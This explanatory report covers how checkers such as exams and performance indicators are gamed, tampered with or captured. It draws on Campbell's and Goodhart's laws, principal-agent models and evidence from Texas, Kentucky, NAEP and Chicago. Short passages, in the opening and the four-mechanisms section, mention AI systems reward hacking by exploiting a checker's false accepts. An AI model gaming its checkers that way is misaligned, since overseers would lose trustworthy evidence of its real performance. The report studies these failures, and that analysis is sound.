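# How checkers are gamed and captured, and which designs keep them informative

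## What is a checker, and what happens when people start to aim at it?

A checker is a procedure, human or automatic, that returns a score or verdict on a piece of work. Examples include school exams, peer review of scientific papers, automatic tests run on new code, and the rules a betting market uses to decide who won. A checker stands in for a target quality that is harder to observe, such as learning, truth or correct code. A checker's informativeness is how much an observer learns about the target quality from the verdict.

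Suppose an end-of-year mathematics exam has 20 questions on a syllabus of 200 topics. A university that reads the mark wants to know how well a pupil knows the whole syllabus. The 20 answers are good evidence of that only if the pupil prepared for all 200 topics, which pupils have good reason to do as long as they don't know the questions in advance. *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, an article on performance ratings in the British health service, notes that the safest course for a student facing an unseen exam is to cover everything. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* points out that anyone who regulates by targets assumes that the measured part can stand for the whole and that "what is omitted does not matter".

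Suppose the school's budget depends on the average exam mark. The teachers go through ten years of old papers, find that only 60 of the 200 topics have ever come up, and spend the spring on those 60. Marks rise, although no one cheated and the questions are as hard as before. The pupils know the 60 topics better than last year's pupils did and the other 140 worse, so a university that interprets marks as it used to will overrate these pupils.

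AI developers now use automatic checkers to supply rewards during training as well as to grade the finished system. When a checker accepts behaviour it should reject, training can strengthen that behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wanted governments to test their social programmes by experiment, described this problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011). The paper sets out what he calls "pessimistic laws": the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that people use it to track.

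Campbell counts these as two laws. One describes damage to the measure, here that marks stop tracking learning, and the other describes damage to the work being measured, here that the school stops teaching 140 topics. A university that knew about the drilling could correct the marks, say by subtracting ten points, but the pupils would still have missed those lessons.

The police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a department solves, shows both kinds of damage. Campbell takes the evidence from Jerome Skolnick's 1966 book on policing. Officers could make the rate misleadingly high by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only once they had solved the crime, and they were hard to catch because nobody else kept a list of complaints. The worse damage came through plea bargaining, in which a prisoner pleads guilty in return for a lighter punishment. A burglar caught in the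 act could get a shorter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, because each confession cleared a case. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. If so, courts were rewarding false confessions, and the police were closing cases while the real burglars were still at large.

A case closer to the school exam comes from Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator exposed them for teaching the children the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. Campbell reports that most people thought this was a scandal but were still arguing over whether contractors should be allowed to coach pupils on similar items from other tests.

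Choosing a better number doesn't obviously help. Soviet planners had several useful indices of factory output, but each became misleading once they made it the official goal. A nail factory made the largest nails when its target was set by weight, and the smallest when it was set by number. During the Vietnam War, American officials replaced wild estimates of enemy casualties with the body count because it was more conservative and easier to verify. Then commanders began to rate battalions by it, and having bodies to count became a military goal in itself. Campbell also blames this pressure for Lieutenant Calley's part in the My Lai massacre, but offers no evidence for that link.

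He rightly calls his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". His neatest comparison is between Chicago's vote counts and its census. The voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census and distrusted the vote counts, and he thinks they were right. He attributes the difference to how the figures were used. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently politicians had done nothing with the census figures. This is a good argument that stakes can outweigh safeguards, but people's trust in a count doesn't show that it was accurate, and he gives no measure of error for either one.

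One of Campbell's own examples also fits the law poorly. He lists the cost-of-living index among the indicators that already feed into political decisions, but two pages later he says it seems "relatively immune to distortion". If every indicator were corrupted in proportion to its use, that index should have been badly distorted. Campbell wanted researchers to study how such indicators were set up, which suggests that he saw the law as a strong tendency that good institutions could resist.

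He writes that achievement tests may well be valuable "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". The problems start when the scores become the goal of the teaching. So the same exam can be a good checker in one school and a poor one in another, and you can't tell which from the questions, because it depends on the consequences attached to the mark.

### Goodhart's joke and Strathern's sentence

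Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, came to a similar thought through monetary policy. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls helping to estimate, around 1970, how much money people in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, both for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, and for a narrower measure. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on credit. Once the controls were gone, banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the estimates implied. The relationship for broad money broke down within a couple of years, though the one for narrow money held.

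Other developed countries had similar trouble, and Goodhart noticed that the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He joked about this in a footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the usual wording, that any regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's own 1997 version leaves out "tend to".

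In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He also grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have weakened some of these relationships anyway.

None of this required anyone to aim at the money figures. According to Steele, a regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when statisticians collected the data. Suppose an education ministry finds that pupils with high marks in mathematics earn more at thirty, and orders every school to raise its marks. The finding was true of schools that taught the syllabus and then examined it, but it may not hold once schools are under orders to raise marks. Goodhart's law is about a correlation that a policy-maker relies on, and doesn't include Campbell's claim that the pressure corrupts the work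 itself. Goodhart's later account adds that authorities who have set a target want to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation when they see it.

Most people quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's account cites her sentence as a restatement of his idea and dates it to 1997, the year she published *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities. Hoskin (1996) had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", and her reference list includes his chapter.

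Strathern's sentence is easy to remember but claims too much. Campbell says the pressure on a measure grows with its use, whereas her wording implies that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. A class test that decides who wins a book token is a target too, yet it probably keeps most of its value. Her paper is closer to Campbell, since she holds that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". British universities still have this problem. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the higher education think tank HEPI, describes academics and managers who manage publication portfolios, fit research topics to what they think journals want and optimise teaching indicators. It presents some of this as self-defence by people trying to survive in a demanding system.

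### Gaming, tampering and capture

A school can raise its exam results without raising learning in several ways, and they leave different traces.

Gaming is raising the score without raising the target quality, and without altering the checker or its inputs. A pupil games the exam if she memorises a model answer to a question that comes up every year without understanding it. The Texarkana contractors did this on their pupils' behalf. Every mark in such a case is correct, because the pupil did write the right answer. People can also game a score by choosing whom to serve. Campbell describes an employment office where managers rated staff by the number of people they placed. The staff then concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help.

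Tampering means altering the checker, its records or the data it reads. A teacher who corrects the answer sheets before they reach the examiner is tampering, and so were the police officers who did not record some complaints, because their clearance rate was then calculated correctly from incomplete records. Some cases are harder to classify. Campbell reports rumours that some programmes gave the first of two tests in a way that kept scores low, so that the later gain would look larger. This seems closer to tampering than to gaming, because the programmes were judged on the gain and the first test supplied part of the data used to calculate it.

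Capture means that the people being judged gain influence over the checker's rules, staff, income or judges. Head teachers who win seats on the board that sets the pass mark have captured part of the exam, even if they never touch an answer sheet. The motive is ordinary. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, observed that most administrators prefer to limit evaluations to those whose outcomes they can control, and that ambiguity and the lack of a fair comparison help them keep that control. Outsiders probably find capture harder to spot than altered answer sheets, because the marks can follow the rules and the records can be accurate even though the rules themselves have changed.

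### Inflated scores and lost rankings

Score inflation occurs when scores rise more than the quality they are meant to measure. An exam can have inflated scores and still rank pupils correctly, or rank them wrongly without any inflation. Suppose four pupils' marks match what they know under ordinary teaching, and coaching then adds marks without adding knowledge.

| Pupil | Ordinary teaching | All four coached | Only Ana and Ben coached |
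|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Ben | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Chloe | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Dev | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| Average | 55 | 75 | 75 |

The average is 20 points too high in both coached columns. A minister who takes it as proof of better teaching is wrong in both cases, and could find out only by giving a second test that the pupils hadn't been coached for. The difference between the columns matters to a university with two places to fill. If all four pupils were coached, it still admits Dev and Chloe, so the inflation does not change its choice. If only Ana and Ben were coached, it admits them instead, although they know the least.

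Grading on a curve prevents grade inflation, but it doesn't stop coaching from changing who gets an A. If the school always gives As to the top quarter of the class, the share of As stays fixed, and coached pupils can still take places in that quarter from the others.

Inflation alone can also destroy a ranking when the scale has a top. An opinion piece in Times Higher Education predicts, without giving figures, that once an upper second, or 2.1, becomes the norm for British degrees, employers will demand some other way to tell applicants apart. If nine graduates in ten hold the same class of degree, an employer can use it to separate the tenth from the rest, but not to choose among the nine.

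## Why does aiming at a score make the score less informative?

Coaching spoiled the ranking when only two of the four pupils received it, but not when all four did. To see why, we can treat an exam mark as the sum of three parts: quality, which is what the pupil knows; noise, such as the effect of a headache or a lucky set of questions; and gaming, which is the marks she gains from coaching that teaches her nothing. We assume for now that the three are independent, so knowing one part of a pupil's mark doesn't help predict the others.

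Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much pupils differ, and the variances of independent parts add up. Let quality have variance 1 and noise 0.25. Without gaming, marks have variance 1.25 and explain 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variation in quality. If gaming also has variance 1, marks have variance 2.25 and explain 1/2.25, or about 44%. Suppose quality, noise and gaming all follow bell curves and you pick two pupils at random. The chance that the one with the higher mark knows more is about 85% without gaming and about 73% with it, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

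If coaching gives every pupil exactly ten extra marks, the gain from gaming has zero variance, so the marks still explain 80% of the variation in quality. Marks become less useful for ranking pupils who differ in how able or willing they are to game, so a university choosing between applicants should worry mainly about how unevenly coaching is spread.

Higher stakes make these differences larger. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ both in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in how cheaply they can push their score above it. As the stakes rise, scores reveal more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. The formula in Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) makes each person's gaming proportional to her gaming ability multiplied by the stakes. Doubling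 the stakes therefore doubles the differences in gaming and quadruples their variance. If we add the exam's noise, which their formula leaves out, the numbers fall quickly:

| Stakes | Variance of gaming | Variation in quality that marks explain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80% |
| Half | 0.25 | 67% |
| Full | 1 | 44% |
| Double | 4 | 19% |

The stakes can also depend on how much people trust the score. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) models markets in which scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms. When gaming accounts for most of the variation in scores, making the measure somewhat harder to game can increase gaming, because buyers trust the measure more and pay more for a high score. In the model, this never happens when a fixed number of places go to the highest scorers.

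### Four mechanisms

A score can diverge from its target even when nobody is gaming it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this divergence happens, with or without gaming: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper's "proxy" and "goal" correspond to the score and the target quality here.

The **regressional** mechanism arises whenever someone picks the highest value of an imperfect score. Pupils at the top of the list tend to be both able and lucky. In the exam without gaming, 80% of a pupil's difference from the average score is knowledge and the rest is luck, so pupils who score 20 points above average are, on average, only 16 points above it in knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact measure, but it is easy to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019),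 an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, recommends Bayes' rule, which here means lowering high scores by the amount that is probably due to luck.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, argues that the regressional kind isn't Goodhart's law, because picking the top of the list may lead you to expect too much but isn't the sort of collapse that Goodhart described. This seems right as far as informativeness goes. The marks explain 80% of the variation in quality whether or not anyone picks the top pupil, and she is still the one most likely to be the best.

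The top scorer is the best bet only if huge errors are rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which a measure equals the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a bell curve, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When huge errors are common enough (the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. As a cruder example, suppose a faulty scanner replaces one mark in a thousand with a random number between 0 and 1,000, on an exam marked out of 100. Pupils with 95 are nearly all excellent. Pupils with 400 are average, because every mark above 100 is a scanning error. A university that admits from the very top of the list will do worse than one that admits from the nineties, even though no one has gamed the exam.

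**Extremal** failure occurs when selection reaches scores outside the range in which anyone checked how the score relates to what it is meant to measure. Suppose a scholarship committee has records of pupils who did up to five practice papers, and finds that each paper was associated with about 7.5 points of extra knowledge. The true gain from *p* papers is 10*p* − *p*²/2, which is close to a straight line up to five papers, where the gain is 37.5 points. The committee then picks the applicant who did the most papers, 20. The straight line predicts a gain of 150 points, but the true gain is zero, perhaps because the applicant gave up sleep and lessons to do them.

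The committee's formula was too simple, but Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases in which the formula is right for the observed range and something changes beyond it. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the link between measured speed and damage is different at the top of the scale. According to *Embedded Agency*, this mechanism is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be sharp.

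The **causal** form requires someone to intervene. The intervention raises the score in a way that bypasses whatever made the score and the quality move together. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, a teacher changes the grades, which does nothing for learning. They also describe two tests with correlated scores. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, both scores may rise, but their correlation will probably fall because one of their shared causes has changed.

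*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI training, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. If training rewards length, the answers get longer without getting better. But picking the longest from a set of answers that people wrote before anyone rewarded length would still tend to get you a good one, because the longer answers in that set tend to be more informative. A correlation in old records can therefore be good for choosing among the old cases even when it is useless for deciding what to reward.

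A causal failure can happen even when the facts are right. Someone may use an accurate model of wind speeds to place windmills, but if they build enough of them in one area, the windmills will change the wind.

**Adversarial.** The last mechanism needs a second party with goals of its own. Suppose a tutoring company knows that a university admits the pupils with the highest marks. The company wants places for its clients, so it teaches them exam technique. Its clients then take more than their share of the places, and know less on average than the other pupils who got in. In other cases the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. The standard story is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money, though Manheim and Garrabrant call this a "supposed" event.

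The adversarial category overlaps heavily with the other three, as its inventors acknowledge, because an adversary works by exploiting them. A pupil who finds out about the faulty scanner may learn to trigger the fault, and an AI system in training may come to exploit a checker's false accepts, the wrong answers that it passes. Most of what this report calls gaming and tampering falls into this category. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also argues that the scheme leaves out several kinds of failure that are easiest to describe as a relationship between an employer and a worker. Economists had been studying these failures since at least 1991.

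### Effort moves to the measured task

Economists call the party who pays the principal and the party who does the work the agent. In older models, the agent had one task, and incentives were weak because the agent disliked risk. If luck affects measured output, a large bonus makes the agent's income uncertain. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks. One of their leading examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores.

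Suppose a teacher divides her week between drilling basic skills, which a test measures, and teaching pupils to reason, which it doesn't. An hour of either is equally tiring. She enjoys the job enough to work 40 hours without a bonus, but any hour beyond that is a burden. On a flat salary she gains nothing by favouring either task, so she is willing to split the week as the head teacher asks.

Now the school adds a bonus for test scores. Drilling earns the teacher some money and working on reasoning earns her none, though an hour of either takes the same effort. She therefore moves all her hours to drilling, and may work a few more. If she cares only about pay and effort, even a small bonus is enough to make her switch.

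Suppose the value of her week to the pupils is the square root of the product of her drilling hours and her reasoning hours, so that neither is worth anything without the other. On a flat salary she spends 20 hours on each, and the value is 20. With the bonus she works five hours more but spends all 45 on drilling, and the value falls to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this for a building contractor who can finish on time, which the homeowner can measure, and can be courteous and attend to detail, which the homeowner can't. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. They compare only contracts in which pay changes linearly with measured performance. The traditional argument for weak incentives depends on the contractor disliking risk, but this result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind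 it.

That extreme result depends on the two tasks competing hour for hour. In a less extreme version, each extra hour of drilling displaces only some of the other teaching. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, and still does some of both tasks, the best bonus for an hour's worth of measured work is

*bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d*

where *B₁* is the value of an extra hour of drilling, *B₂* is the value of an extra hour on reasoning, and *d* is the number of reasoning hours that an extra hour of drilling displaces. (Holmstrom and Milgrom write *d* as a ratio of two terms that describe the teacher's costs.) Let both kinds of hour be worth £10. If an hour of drilling displaces half an hour of reasoning, the best bonus is £5. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero.

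The best bonus can also be more than the drilling is worth on its own. If drilling makes reasoning easier to teach, so that an extra hour of drilling leads the teacher to add half an hour on reasoning, then *d* is −0.5 and the best bonus is £15. The best bonus depends on whether the measured work crowds out the rest, so the model isn't a general argument against paying for results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer some evidence from real contracts. At the time, fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant loses part of its long-run value, but a manager on commission would not. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff when each person's sales were hard to measure. These patterns fit the model well, but they show which contracts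 firms choose, not where workers put their effort. Prendergast (1999), reviewing research on incentives, reports that later studies did find workers reallocating effort as the model predicts. He also draws out the prediction that people in complex jobs will rarely have explicit pay-for-performance contracts.

The case for a flat salary depends on the 40 hours that the teacher works willingly. If she did nothing without a bonus, a flat salary would buy nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume some effort without incentive pay. That assumption seems reasonable for most teachers but less obviously so for, say, someone packing boxes.

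In this model, no one corrupts the test and it remains a sound measure of basic skills, but observers can no longer use those skills to infer what else students have learned. Suppose teachers on flat salaries split their time evenly between drilling and teaching reasoning, but differ in how many hours they work. Classes with high marks will then tend to reason better too, because harder-working teachers improve both. Once a bonus leads teachers to spend every hour on drilling, an observer can't use differences in marks to judge which class learned to reason.

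George Baker, an economist, made a related point in 1992: a measure is useful to the extent that its response to effort matches the response of the true goal. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe his model, an imperfect measure leads the worker to put effort in the wrong places, so the employer does best with weaker incentives than the standard theory suggests. Consider a teacher whose pay depends on marks, and who can spend an extra hour in either of two ways:

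| One extra hour of | Marks on a predictable exam | Marks on an unpredictable exam | Knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling past papers | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Teaching the syllabus | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The teacher's pupils gain one unit of knowledge when she drills past papers for the predictable exam, and three when she teaches the syllabus for the unpredictable one. Both exams might have ranked schools equally well in earlier years, when nobody drilled, so the school could not have used their track records to choose between them. A noisy exam that responds to effort in the right way can also be a better basis for pay than a precise exam that doesn't.

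### When a targeted score stays informative

In the unpredictable exam, the teacher aims entirely at the marks and does no harm, because the easiest way to raise them is to teach. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) models this case formally, with an evaluator who chooses a scoring rule and people who decide how to spend effort to improve the features it counts. The paper works out exactly when some rule can lead them to invest in real improvement instead of gaming, and argues against treating all effort to score well as gaming.

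*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve, which takes more effort but is certain to work, or manipulate, which takes less effort but may fail. The overall pattern depends only on the relative effort and effectiveness of the two, so moving the pass mark changes only which people do what. Many people improve if doing so takes little effort, but if it takes a great deal, everyone who does anything manipulates. In every version, people close to the pass mark prefer to manipulate, so designers should expect some gaming there even on a well-designed test. The paper suggests a parallel with figures showing that students who cheat tend to have higher grades, but this is weak support because high grades don't put a student near a pass mark.

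A score can also stay informative when all the extra effort is wasted. Suppose coaching teaches nothing, but an able pupil needs one hour to gain a mark while a weak pupil needs three. If each spends 30 hours, the able pupil gains 30 marks and the weak one gains 10. The gap grows by 20 marks, so the university can tell them apart more easily. Frankel and Kartik note that this is a standard result in economics, which goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling. If people with more of the target quality always need less effort to raise their score a little further, an observer who understands the incentives can work out each person's quality exactly.

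The 44% figure assumes that quality and gaming are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, with the variances still at 1 for each and 0.25 for noise, marks explain 69% of the variation in quality. Above a correlation of about 0.72, marks explain more than the 80% they explained when nobody gamed, because better pupils also game more, which widens the differences in marks and makes the noise matter less. If weaker pupils game more, with a correlation of −0.5, marks explain only 20%. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about prediction algorithms, which can become more accurate under manipulation if the people who find it easy to manipulate them are also the ones who have the outcome being predicted.

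So in theory, some measures stay informative after people target them. Brazil provides a good test of whether this happens in practice. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studied a national school-leaving exam, the ENEM. The government used it to measure the quality of high schools, so many pupils sat it with little personally at stake. Between 2009 and 2017, selective federal universities dropped their own entrance exams and adopted the ENEM, in different years in different states. Since most Brazilians study close to home, similar pupils took the same kind of exam with very different stakes. The researchers compared changes in results in states where universities had adopted the exam with changes elsewhere, and linked each pupil's marks to later university records.

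The higher stakes raised private school pupils' marks, especially at schools with a curriculum built around test preparation, and this widened the gap in average marks between private and public school pupils by roughly 10%. The marks' correlations with whether students stayed at university and graduated also rose, by roughly 10 to 30%, although the independence assumption implies that the marks should have become less informative. The correlations also rose among students on the same university courses, so the improvement didn't come only from higher marks getting people into courses that were easier to finish. The results for earnings were inconclusive because the wage data came too early in people's careers.

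Answers to individual questions suggest why. Private school pupils improved across a wide range of skills, and tended to improve most on those that best predicted how students did at university. Preparing for this exam seems to have been a fairly good way to prepare for a degree. Higher stakes may also have removed the noise caused by some pupils not trying very hard when the exam didn't count, though this is my guess and not a finding of the study.

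This evidence comes from one exam in one country, and the stakes fell on the pupils, who benefit from their own learning in a way that a teacher working for a bonus doesn't. It still shows that a measure can improve after becoming a target. So Strathern's sentence isn't universally true, and neither is Goodhart's 1997 version without "tend to".

Whether gaming makes marks less informative also depends on what the reader wants to learn from them. Reyes and colleagues point out that, in theory, recruiters could prefer scores either with or without gaming, because gaming ability may partly reflect work ethic or the capacity to learn. A university looking for students who will graduate has reason to want marks that reflect those traits. A ministry that used the same marks to compare schools from year to year would have seen the gap between private and public schools grow by a tenth, and could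 easily have missed that a change in university admissions caused it.

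## How much of a rise in school test scores is learning?

Researchers check whether rising scores reflect learning by seeing if scores also rise on an audit test, a second exam on the same material that schools have no reason to prepare for. In the United States they usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests a sample of pupils in every state. NAEP doesn't give scores to individual pupils or schools, so nobody's diploma or job depends on it. Trained administrators run the session instead of the class teacher. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more of a subject than one pupil could get through.

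Suppose scores rise by 30 points on the state's test and by the equivalent of 10 on NAEP. The other 20 points may be inflation, but pupils may also have learned things that the state teaches and NAEP doesn't test. An audit test like NAEP therefore gives a rough upper estimate of inflation, which is more accurate the more closely the two tests match.

### Texas and Kentucky

In the 1990s, Texas pupils had to pass a state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school. The scores also affected how the state judged teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the rise with Texas pupils' gains on NAEP. It measured gains in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on the spread of pupils' scores, which makes different tests comparable. For scale,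 third-graders in small classes in Tennessee read about 0.25 SD better than those in large ones.

Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders in Texas rose by 0.31 SD on the TAAS, the state test, and by 0.13 SD on NAEP, a national test. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the TAAS, up to 0.49 SD, while pupils of colour as a group gained 0.15 SD on NAEP. For every group, the gain on NAEP was less than half the gain on the TAAS. Reading scores were also rising nationally, and white pupils in Texas gained only 0.08 SD more than the national trend, about a quarter of their gain on the TAAS.

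Texas did better in fourth-grade mathematics, where its pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43 SD on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well ahead of the country, although their TAAS gains were much larger. Other researchers at RAND, where Klein worked, had recently praised Texas for its NAEP results. Their study and Klein's mostly address different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents them as directly conflicting. Texas pupils could have learned more than pupils elsewhere even if the TAAS exaggerated their gains.

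The gap between black and white pupils also differed between the two tests. It was large and grew slightly on NAEP, but on the TAAS it shrank until it was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Some of the narrowing may have happened because the TAAS was too easy for the best pupils, who could not score any higher.

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. Pupils who did well on the TAAS mathematics test tended to do well on a second mathematics test, with a correlation of 0.46. School averages normally agree better than individual scores do, because luck cancels out, and the averages on the researchers' own tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with one another. But the correlation between schools' averages on the two mathematics tests was 0.02, so a school's TAAS average was almost no help in predicting how its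 pupils did on the other test. If some schools drilled hard for the TAAS and others didn't, that would produce this pattern. The researchers were rightly reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools that didn't represent the state.

Kentucky's programme of the 1990s, KIRIS, tested the idea, still popular with many reformers, that teaching to a test should do no harm if the test matches the state's curriculum standards closely enough. A 2008 commentary in Education Week by Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at Harvard, counts KIRIS among the most serious cases of score inflation that researchers have found. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) surveyed Kentucky teachers, who gave test preparation and familiarity with the test much more credit for their schools' first gains than better knowledge or skills.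 These are only opinions, but the teachers had little reason to play down their own results.

Some real improvement may have followed. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that Kentucky's fourth-graders scored higher in reading on NAEP in 1998 than in 1994. Officials confirmed the gain only after a researcher checked whether it came from leaving out pupils with disabilities. An audit test can also mislead if the mix of pupils who take it changes.

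### The gap across many states

Texas and Kentucky may not be typical, because they attracted attention for their large gains. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found considerable inflation in several states, including some with very different testing systems. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that Jacob's figures for four states in the 1990s imply that state scores rose 0.08 SD more than NAEP scores every two years, and that Ho found the same gap across 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

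*Two Watches* covers 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic years, and finds that state scores rise relative to NAEP scores by about 0.05 SD every two years. Between 2022 and 2024, state scores rose by 0.05 SD on average while NAEP scores didn't move. Parents who saw only the state results would have thought schools were recovering from the pandemic. Over ten years, a gap growing at that rate would reach 0.25 SD, as much as the benefit of small classes in Tennessee. In practice, states often replace their tests, which interrupts the series.

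The gap between state and NAEP gains was zero between 2011 and 2013, and it reversed between 2019 and 2022, when state scores fell slightly further than NAEP scores. The paper doesn't claim that score inflation caused the whole gap, since some of it may come from differences in what the tests cover.

State scores with this much upward bias can still be useful. The paper estimates how far various methods would miss a state's true two-year change on NAEP. The fourth row below follows from its figures but isn't in the paper.

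| How to estimate a state's true change on NAEP | Typical error (SD) |
|---|---|
| Take the state test's change at face value | 0.087 |
| Subtract the average gap from it | 0.072 |
| Use the change that NAEP measured | 0.046 |
| Assume every state changed by the average | 0.032 |
| Start from the average and adjust a little for the state test | 0.025 |
| Do the same, using NAEP's measurement as well | 0.022 |

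NAEP's own measurement does surprisingly badly because NAEP tests a fairly small sample in each state and two-year changes are small. The state test does better once the analyst discounts it heavily. In these data, a state whose scores on its own test rose by 0.10 SD more than average would be expected to gain only about 0.02 SD more than average on NAEP. Most of the improvement in the table comes from assuming that states are alike, and the state test adds a modest amount.

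### How ordinary teaching inflates a score

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes two ways test preparation can inflate scores without anyone cheating. The first is reallocation, in which teachers move time towards the topics the test covers. Suppose a syllabus has four equally important topics and the test covers two of them. After teachers reallocate their time, pupils gain 10 points on each tested topic and lose 6 on each of the others. The test score rises by 10 points, but knowledge of the whole syllabus rises on average by (10 + 10 − 6 − 6)/4, or 2 points, so a fifth of the rise is learning.

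Koretz and Béguin give each element of performance two weights: its effect on the score and its importance to what the score is supposed to tell people. If marks simply add up, then

*inflation = sum over all elements of (weight in the test − weight in the target) × change in performance*

A mismatch in the weights does little harm until teachers start to improve the heavily weighted elements and leave the rest.

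Coaching, the second way, concentrates on unimportant details of the test, which have zero weight in the target. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, and one preparation book for a Massachusetts test told pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who does this can answer the question without understanding the theorem. Coaching therefore inflates the marks on the topic itself, whereas reallocation leaves those marks accurate and makes only the total misleading.

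Both methods depend on knowing roughly what will come up. Texas published its questions after each TAAS, and the next year's test looked much like the last. Repetition can make questions easier even when it is unintended. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, in which questions that copied both the mathematics and the style of earlier ones were easier than questions that shared only the mathematics. Matching the test to the standards didn't protect Kentucky from score inflation, because a test can cover the right material and still ask about it in the same way every year. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, concludes that policymakers can't rely on alignment alone.

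Jacob compared results on individual questions to try to find out which differences between the tests mattered in Texas. Obvious differences, such as NAEP's written answers and its use of calculators, did not explain why scores rose faster on the TAAS. Differences in skills and format explained the gap for fourth-graders, but the eighth-grade gap remains unexplained.

### Cheating in Chicago

Some teachers changed pupils' exam answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year.

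Their method looks for large gains that vanish the next year, when pupils move to an honest teacher, together with odd patterns of answers. It first predicts how each pupil would answer each question, using past scores and background. It then measures four kinds of departure from those predictions:

- a run of consecutive questions on which several pupils gave identical answers
- unusually similar answers across the whole class
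- unusual agreement on just a few questions
- pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong

In most classrooms, odd answer patterns were unrelated to whether scores jumped and then fell back. But such jumps were far more common in the few per cent of classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt treat the excess as cheating, which lets them estimate the total amount of cheating without proving any single case.

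Cheating was more common in low-scoring schools that risked probation, and it increased in the affected grades when Chicago stopped automatically promoting failing pupils. *Rotten Apples* describes this as a strong response to relatively minor changes in incentives.

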